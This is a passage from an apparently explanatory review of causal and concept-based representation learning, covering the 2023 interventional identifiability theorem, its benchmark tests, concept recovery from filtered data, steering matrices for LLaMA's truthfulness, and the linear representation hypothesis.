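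They tested three methods, each from a different family, and chose the 2023 algorithm to represent those that rely on interventions. To suit its assumptions, they drew the inputs from a linear Gaussian causal model and used interventions that shift the mean. They took 10,000 images in each of six environments. They also trained a simple neural network to imitate the tunnel and used it to produce a noise-free synthetic copy of the dataset.

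| Data | MCC | Graph errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Synthetic copy | 0.891 | 2.0 |

On the real images, the algorithm also returned very different graphs when run from five random starting points. A simple network trained with the correct answers could recover all five inputs from the images, so the images did contain the needed information.

The other two methods did about as badly on the synthetic copy as on the real data. One compares several simultaneous views of a scene, and it could not recover the filter angles from the images even when a second view was a nearly exact measurement of the angle. The other learns from sequences over time. Gamella and colleagues could therefore trace only the 2023 algorithm's failure to the difference between the two datasets.

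Gamella and colleagues attribute this result to noise in the mixing, and suggest that this noise may make the interventions too hard to detect in the latent space. The light source flickers about 2,000 times a second, the camera adds noise, and the filter angles change the strength of both effects. The theory allows for independent noise added to f(Z), but the noise here depends on the latent variables, so the deconvolution step doesn't apply. The 2023 implementation assumes no noise.

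The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on comparing two datasets that may differ in other ways, since the simulator only imitates the tunnel. Adding realistic noise to the simulator would test the diagnosis more directly. Poor implementation is a less likely explanation, because Gamella and colleagues searched widely over training settings, first checked their code on synthetic data like that of the original paper, and had help from Buchholz in running the algorithm. Their later published corrections mainly concern the injectivity of the tunnel's mixing function and a metric for the multi-view method, so the scores above remain valid.

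The experiment tests only the mixing function. The causal links between the inputs were artificial, so the results don't show how often real latent variables are linear and Gaussian. Cell biology motivated much of this work, but applying the algorithm there would involve that uncertainty as well as noisy measurements. No biological application of the algorithm appears to have been published.

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark that compares methods on realistic simulated scenes. One row of its results, labelled "Contrastive Learning", cites the 2023 paper but tests a different method, so its average MCC of 0.43 is not evidence about the algorithm of Buchholz and colleagues. According to the benchmark's description of the implementation, the method trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair, as in SimCLR, and uses neither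 interventions nor a quadratic last layer.

The benchmark suggests the difficulty is common. On three scenes with still images, no method that learned without the correct answers had an average MCC above 0.58, while a supervised network reached 0.99. Chen and colleagues deliberately tested the methods on data that break some of their assumptions. When they generated a new version of one scene with enough environments for the best method, that method's MCC clearly improved.

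### Finite samples and approximate models

The theorems assume that the learner knows the exact distribution of X in every environment. The 2023 paper leaves open how many samples a learner needs when working from finite data. Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, gave the first analysis of the number of samples needed to learn from interventions. According to Lee and colleagues, it bounds the error by a multiple of n^(−1/4) for n samples, under linear mixing without noise, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

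Lee and colleagues improve the rate to about n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as much data halves the error. They also show that the learner recovers the correct graph with high probability if the strength of the weakest link exceeds a threshold, which falls at the same rate. As of March 2026, they knew of no other error bounds in the field.

Their proof is unlikely to extend directly to nonlinear mixing. Their interventions set the targets to zero, which removes dimensions from the data, and the learner infers the targets from the missing dimensions. The earlier counterexample showed that such interventions are not enough under general mixing. For the setting of the 2023 theorem, experiments are still the only guide to the number of samples needed.

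Real data will also satisfy the assumptions only approximately. Buchholz and Schölkopf study this problem in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* and find that some identifiability results offer little practical help. In one experiment, they mixed two Gaussian variables with a piecewise linear approximation of the radius-dependent twist. In theory, this mixing function is identifiable up to linear maps because it is piecewise linear. But when they started a VAE at the correct solution, training moved it to a simple orthogonal map. The data distribution was so close to that of a simpler model that the VAE's bias toward simple functions determined the result.

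This fragility, like that of the polynomial result, comes from restricting f. The 2023 theorem doesn't restrict f, but nobody has proved that recovery degrades gradually when the latent variables are only nearly linear and Gaussian. The tests with other noise distributions are encouraging, but they cover one kind of departure from these assumptions in one small setting.

Buchholz and Schölkopf prove a guarantee of this gradual kind for a different problem. They assume independent, non-Gaussian latent variables and a mixing function that nearly preserves distances between neighbouring points. Θ measures how far the function is from preserving these distances exactly. For small Θ, a suitable method achieves an MCC of at least 1 − CΘ², where C doesn't depend on the mixing function. However, choosing the right representation requires solving a difficult optimisation problem, and causally linked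 Gaussian variables violate both assumptions about the latent variables.

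## From causal variables to concepts in foundation models

To apply the 2023 theorem to photographs or text, a researcher would have to intervene on every latent variable behind them, and there may be thousands. Ravikumar and four of his five co-authors later chose a smaller goal. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz et al., NeurIPS 2024), they try to recover only the concepts someone cares about, such as the redness of an object.

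Their other reason is that the true causes of a dataset need not mean anything to people. People also keep inventing concepts, such as the mobile phone, which nobody had thought of a century ago, so a fixed list of generative factors is unlikely to match the concepts people want. And experimenters can't set some concepts, such as psychological traits, at will.

### Concepts and filtered data

Rajendran and colleagues keep the equation X = f(Z), with f injective and differentiable, but Z now only has to be a representation in which the concepts of interest are linear, rather than the true cause of X. They take this assumption from many experiments on trained networks, which often seem to encode concepts linearly.

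A concept is a matrix A, and a data point has the concept to degree b if AZ = b. If A has a single row a, the concept is atomic, and its value is one number, ⟨a, Z⟩. Redness could be an atomic concept. "Small and dark red" would need two rows, one for size and one for redness.

The data come from filtering. Someone starts with a base collection of images, takes a noisy reading of each one's redness, and keeps those with a reading of b. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the images that remain have latent density

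p_b(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ²),

where p is the density of the base collection. Rajendran and colleagues call this a concept conditional distribution. For a concept with several rows, there is one exponential factor per row.

Filtering data is different from intervening on a variable. In the model Z₂ = Z₁ + ε₂, setting Z₂ high leaves Z₁ unchanged, but selecting samples in which Z₂ is high also selects for high values of Z₁. Filtered data are much easier to obtain, however, because they don't require an experiment. Hospitals produce them when they admit patients by severity, and captions can be used to select images labelled "a dog".

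### Why n + 2 datasets are enough

Under the theorem, n atomic concepts can typically be recovered from n + 2 datasets, one of them the base collection. The learner obtains the value of each concept for every data point, up to order, scale and a constant shift. The number of datasets doesn't depend on the number of latent variables, so five concepts need seven datasets even if there are 1,000 latent variables. The 2023 theorem would require at least 1,000 interventions in that case. Fewer datasets are enough here because the learner recovers less, finding out nothing about f in directions that no filter involves.

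The filters must also be varied enough. Let M have one row per filtered dataset and one column per concept, with the entry 1/σ² if the dataset was filtered on that concept and 0 otherwise. Let B be the same matrix with each nonzero entry multiplied by the filter value b. The theorem requires that:

- the concept vectors are linearly independent, and M has rank n;
- some vector v satisfies vM = 0 while every entry of vB is nonzero;
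- for any two concepts, some dataset is filtered on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first.

Without the last condition, a learner who saw only large red objects could not tell redness from size.

Two concepts, redness r and size s, show what v is for. Let σ = 1, and put the filter value at 0 in the datasets filtered on one concept and at 1 in the dataset filtered on both. Leaving out constants, the log-odds against the base data are:

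| Filtered on | Row of M | Row of B | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | −r²/2 |
| Size | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | −s²/2 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −r²/2 − s²/2 + r + s |

With v = (1, 1, −1), vM = 0 and vB = (−1, −1), so the condition holds. Applying v to the log-odds adds the first two and subtracts the third, which cancels the squares and leaves −(r + s).

The first two datasets determine r and s except for their signs, and r + s determines the signs. For example, if r is 2 and s is −1, their squares allow four sign combinations, whose sums are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the correct one gives 1. Ties occur only where r = −s, a negligible set of points where continuity settles the signs. If the third dataset had also used the filter value 0, the linear part would have vanished and the signs would have stayed unknown. The 2023 algorithm got stuck on the same ambiguity when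 its interventions had no mean shifts.

The learner doesn't need to know M, because the proof reconstructs it from the dimensions of surfaces. The log-odds for the redness dataset are highest where r = 0, a surface with one dimension fewer than the data. For the dataset filtered on both concepts, they are highest on a surface with two dimensions fewer. Adding the two log-odds gives a function that is also highest on a surface with two dimensions fewer, not three, so the redness dataset's concept must be one of the two used to filter the other dataset. This works under nonlinear mixing because the mixing function can bend these surfaces without changing their dimension.

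Rajendran and colleagues suspect that n + 1 datasets might sometimes be enough, though proving it would probably take more complicated algebra. Adapting an older proof technique would have required 2n + 1 datasets.

### What carries over from 2023

Both proofs subtract log-densities to cancel the unknown stretching by f, and both work with quadratic log-odds. The quadratic terms in the 2023 proof come from the latent variables, which are Gaussian in every environment, whereas those in the 2024 proof come from the filter. Dividing the filtered density by the base density removes p and leaves the exponential factor, so the latent variables can have any density. The Gaussian assumption now applies to the errors made by whoever did the filtering.

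| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | All d latent variables, causal graph | n chosen concepts |
| Data | Interventions on every latent variable | Data filtered on the concepts |
| Datasets | d + 1 or more | Usually n + 2 |
| Latent distribution | Linear Gaussian model | Any density |
| Gaussian part | The latent noise | The filter's noise |

An assumption about the filter is easier to defend than one about the causes of photographs, although real annotators may well make errors that are asymmetric, or larger for some values than for others. A filter also usually requires somebody who can already recognise the concept, at least roughly, whereas an experimenter in the 2023 paper's setting could disturb a mechanism without knowing what it was. The method is therefore better suited to locating known concepts than to discovering unknown causes.

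The learner also no longer recovers the causal graph, so it can't predict what an intervention would do. If the concepts happen to be causal variables, the learner could then apply ordinary causal discovery to their recovered values. Rajendran and colleagues point out that this would still be difficult, but much easier than the original problem.

Ravikumar also co-wrote a paper with a narrower but still causal goal. In *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations*, Chen, Bello and colleagues (2024) try to identify only which latent variables changed their mechanism between environments. Their example is a 50-question personality test, where the environments are countries and the latent variables are five traits. Two environments are enough, and an intervention may affect several variables and add or reverse links between them.

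The method detects changed rows in the causal model's matrix B, which is not the matrix of filter values above. Independent component analysis, a standard technique for separating mixed independent signals, recovers the rows multiplied by a fixed unknown matrix, up to order and sign. Chen, Bello and colleagues match the rows across environments by the shape of each variable's noise distribution, then check which ones differ. This works only if the mixing is linear and at most one variable has Gaussian noise, because rotations of independent Gaussian signals can't be detected. The result therefore doesn't cover the 2023 setting.

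### Tests on synthetic data and images

To learn concepts, Rajendran and colleagues reuse the contrastive algorithm, again giving the last layer the form of the log-odds. This version is simpler, with no term for links between variables and no penalty on cycles. They tested it on two to four concepts among three to eight latent variables drawn from a mixture of three Gaussians. R², the share of variance explained, was between 0.94 and 0.99, and MCC was between 0.86 and 0.98.

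These were easy conditions, since the nonlinear mixing network had a single hidden layer of 16 units and the learner's last layer was built with knowledge of the concepts behind each dataset. Rajendran and colleagues also report lower accuracy in larger problems, with an R² of 0.76 and an MCC of 0.72 for four concepts among 25 latent variables under nonlinear mixing. The theorem shows that the number of datasets needed doesn't grow with the number of latent variables, but it doesn't cover how many samples are needed or how hard the model is to train.

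Rajendran and colleagues also examined two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. Captions act somewhat like filters. If both versions had recovered the same concepts, their values for those concepts should be linearly related. Using labelled images of simple 3D scenes, they fitted a direction for each of six properties in each version, then compared the values. The correlation was 0.95 for shape and between 0.83 and 0.86 for the colours of floor, wall and object, but 0.53 for scale. For orientation it was −0.70 (the sign is arbitrary). The orientation value tracked only the size of the viewing angle, not whether the view was from the left or the right.

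The colours may do worse than shape because hue is not atomic, as describing a colour usually takes at least two numbers. The low figure for scale is harder to explain. The test used labels to find the directions, so it is evidence about whether concepts are linear, but not about whether filtered datasets are enough to find them. Rajendran and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain CLIP, whose training objective differs from theirs.

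### Steering a language model

The last experiment aims to make a language model more truthful. It builds on an existing technique called Inference-Time Intervention, which records the model's internal activations for pairs of true and false answers to the same questions and averages the differences to get a steering vector. While the model answers, the technique adds a multiple of this vector to the activations of selected attention heads, the components that pass information between words.

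A single difference would make a poor steering vector, because two answers differ in more than truth. Suppose activations have one component for truth and one for formality, and three pairs of answers differ by (1, 0.5), (1, −0.4) and (1, −0.1). The truth component is the same each time, while the formality components cancel, so the average is (1, 0). *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), the preprint version, makes this argument about directions perpendicular to truth, where the fluctuations should average out.

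The conference version is more careful. The average does not include another concept if that concept has the same value within each pair, or if its differences are independent and centred on zero. If the true answers in the training set were consistently more formal than the false ones, the average would include formality too, however many pairs there were. We also can't assume that other concepts are perpendicular to truth, because the theorem recovers representations only up to a linear map, which can change the angle between two concepts to almost anything.

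Rajendran and colleagues then replace the average with a weighted one. A pair counts for more if its question resembles the one the model is answering, as measured by a separate sentence-embedding model:

η(x) = Σᵢ ⟨λ(x), λ(cᵢ)⟩ (h(cᵢᵀ) − h(cᵢᶠ)).

Here λ is the sentence embedding, cᵢ is the question of pair i, and h gives the activations for its true (T) and false (F) answers. Because the sum is linear in λ(x), a matrix computed in advance can produce the steering vector for any question, hence the name steering matrices.

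They tested this on LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model, using the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA. This benchmark has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The KL divergence measures how far steering moved the model's next-word probabilities from their original values.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 25.7 | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8 | 0.02 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 27.0 | 0.06 |
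| Mean difference | 28.8 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5 | 0.41 |

Steering matrices improved on the plain average by 0.7 points, but their accuracy has an error of about 2 points over three runs. They also disturbed the model more. So there is no good evidence that they are better, and Rajendran and colleagues present them only as a proof of concept.

The experiment doesn't test the theorem either. It assumes that pre-training has already made the model's representation of truth linear, on the grounds that the training data are diverse, and it never recovers a concept from n + 2 filtered datasets. It also relies on matched pairs, which the 2023 paper's setup was designed to avoid.

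### Are concepts linear?

Much therefore depends on whether language models represent concepts linearly, and if so, why. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), which Ravikumar also co-wrote, offers two explanations. A language model turns a context into a vector f and each possible next word into a vector g, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(f·g). After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore f·(g(king) − g(queen)).

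Suppose the odds of a male word against a female one don't depend on the other concepts. Then g(man) − g(woman) and g(king) − g(queen) must have the same inner product with f in every context that leaves gender open. So the two differences must be equal, except in directions orthogonal to f in all those contexts, which is what it means for gender to be linear.

Real concepts rarely satisfy this condition, since it holds mainly when they are independent. The other explanation comes from training. When the context determines the gender, the model must push the wrong word's probability toward zero, which it can do only by making the products ever larger. Gradient descent on this kind of loss is known to converge to the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. That direction is the same for king and queen as for man and woman. Jiang and colleagues prove this for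 a simplified part of the training problem.

In their simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept were nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, they found the predicted match between directions for contexts and for words, but it was much weaker. They also found that different concepts were nearly perpendicular, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

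This explanation departs from the 2023 approach because Jiang and colleagues allow that different models may fit the data, with the training method determining which one is learned. They suggest that a purely statistical account of recovering the true model may be incomplete for large models.

More recent evidence supports linearity for some concepts but not others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples to the claim that all features are linear: language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks encode a word's position in concentric layers. A circle can still fit the 2024 definition, which allows a concept to have two rows, but concentric layers can't, because distance from a centre is not a linear function.

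Whether a model represents a relation linearly seems to depend on how often the related things occur together in the training data. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear relations for frequent pairs, such as countries and capitals, but not for companies and their chief executives. The choice of concept also matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99%.

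Steering generally works best in a model's middle layers. Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025) studied six properties, including truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, and found the strongest effects at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The proofs of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the last layer, and Lee, Canby and colleagues list this mismatch as one of the field's open problems. They also warn that a classifier may be able to read a concept from a layer even if the model doesn't use that concept. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as steering.

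### What pre-training learns

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) drop the idea of true latent variables altogether in *Contextures*, an ICML paper with Ravikumar as last author. They argue that the representations foundation models learn come from the association between an input and a context. For an image, the context might be a caption, a label or a cropped copy. Zhai (2025) develops the same theory in a doctoral thesis, also titled *Contextures*, that Ravikumar co-supervised.

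With finitely many inputs and contexts, the association is a table giving the probability of each context for each input. The best representation with d numbers per input keeps the d strongest patterns in this table, much as principal component analysis does. Inputs with the same context probabilities get the same representation. Zhai and colleagues prove that many supervised and self-supervised training methods target these patterns or a reweighted version of them.

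The newer theory determines only the space that the patterns span, so applying any invertible linear map to a good representation gives an equally good one. Theorem 3 of the 2023 paper leaves the same ambiguity, but its target is a set of real causes. In the newer theory, the target depends on the context the designer picks, and a different context may give a different representation of the same data.

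This also limits the benefit of scale. Once a model is large enough to capture the strongest patterns, making it larger helps little, and further progress needs better contexts. A useful context is moderately associated with the input, because neither an exact copy of the input nor pure noise adds anything. Zhai and colleagues review earlier work, including the 2023 paper, and remark that some results on recovering causal representations need "stringent parametric assumptions".
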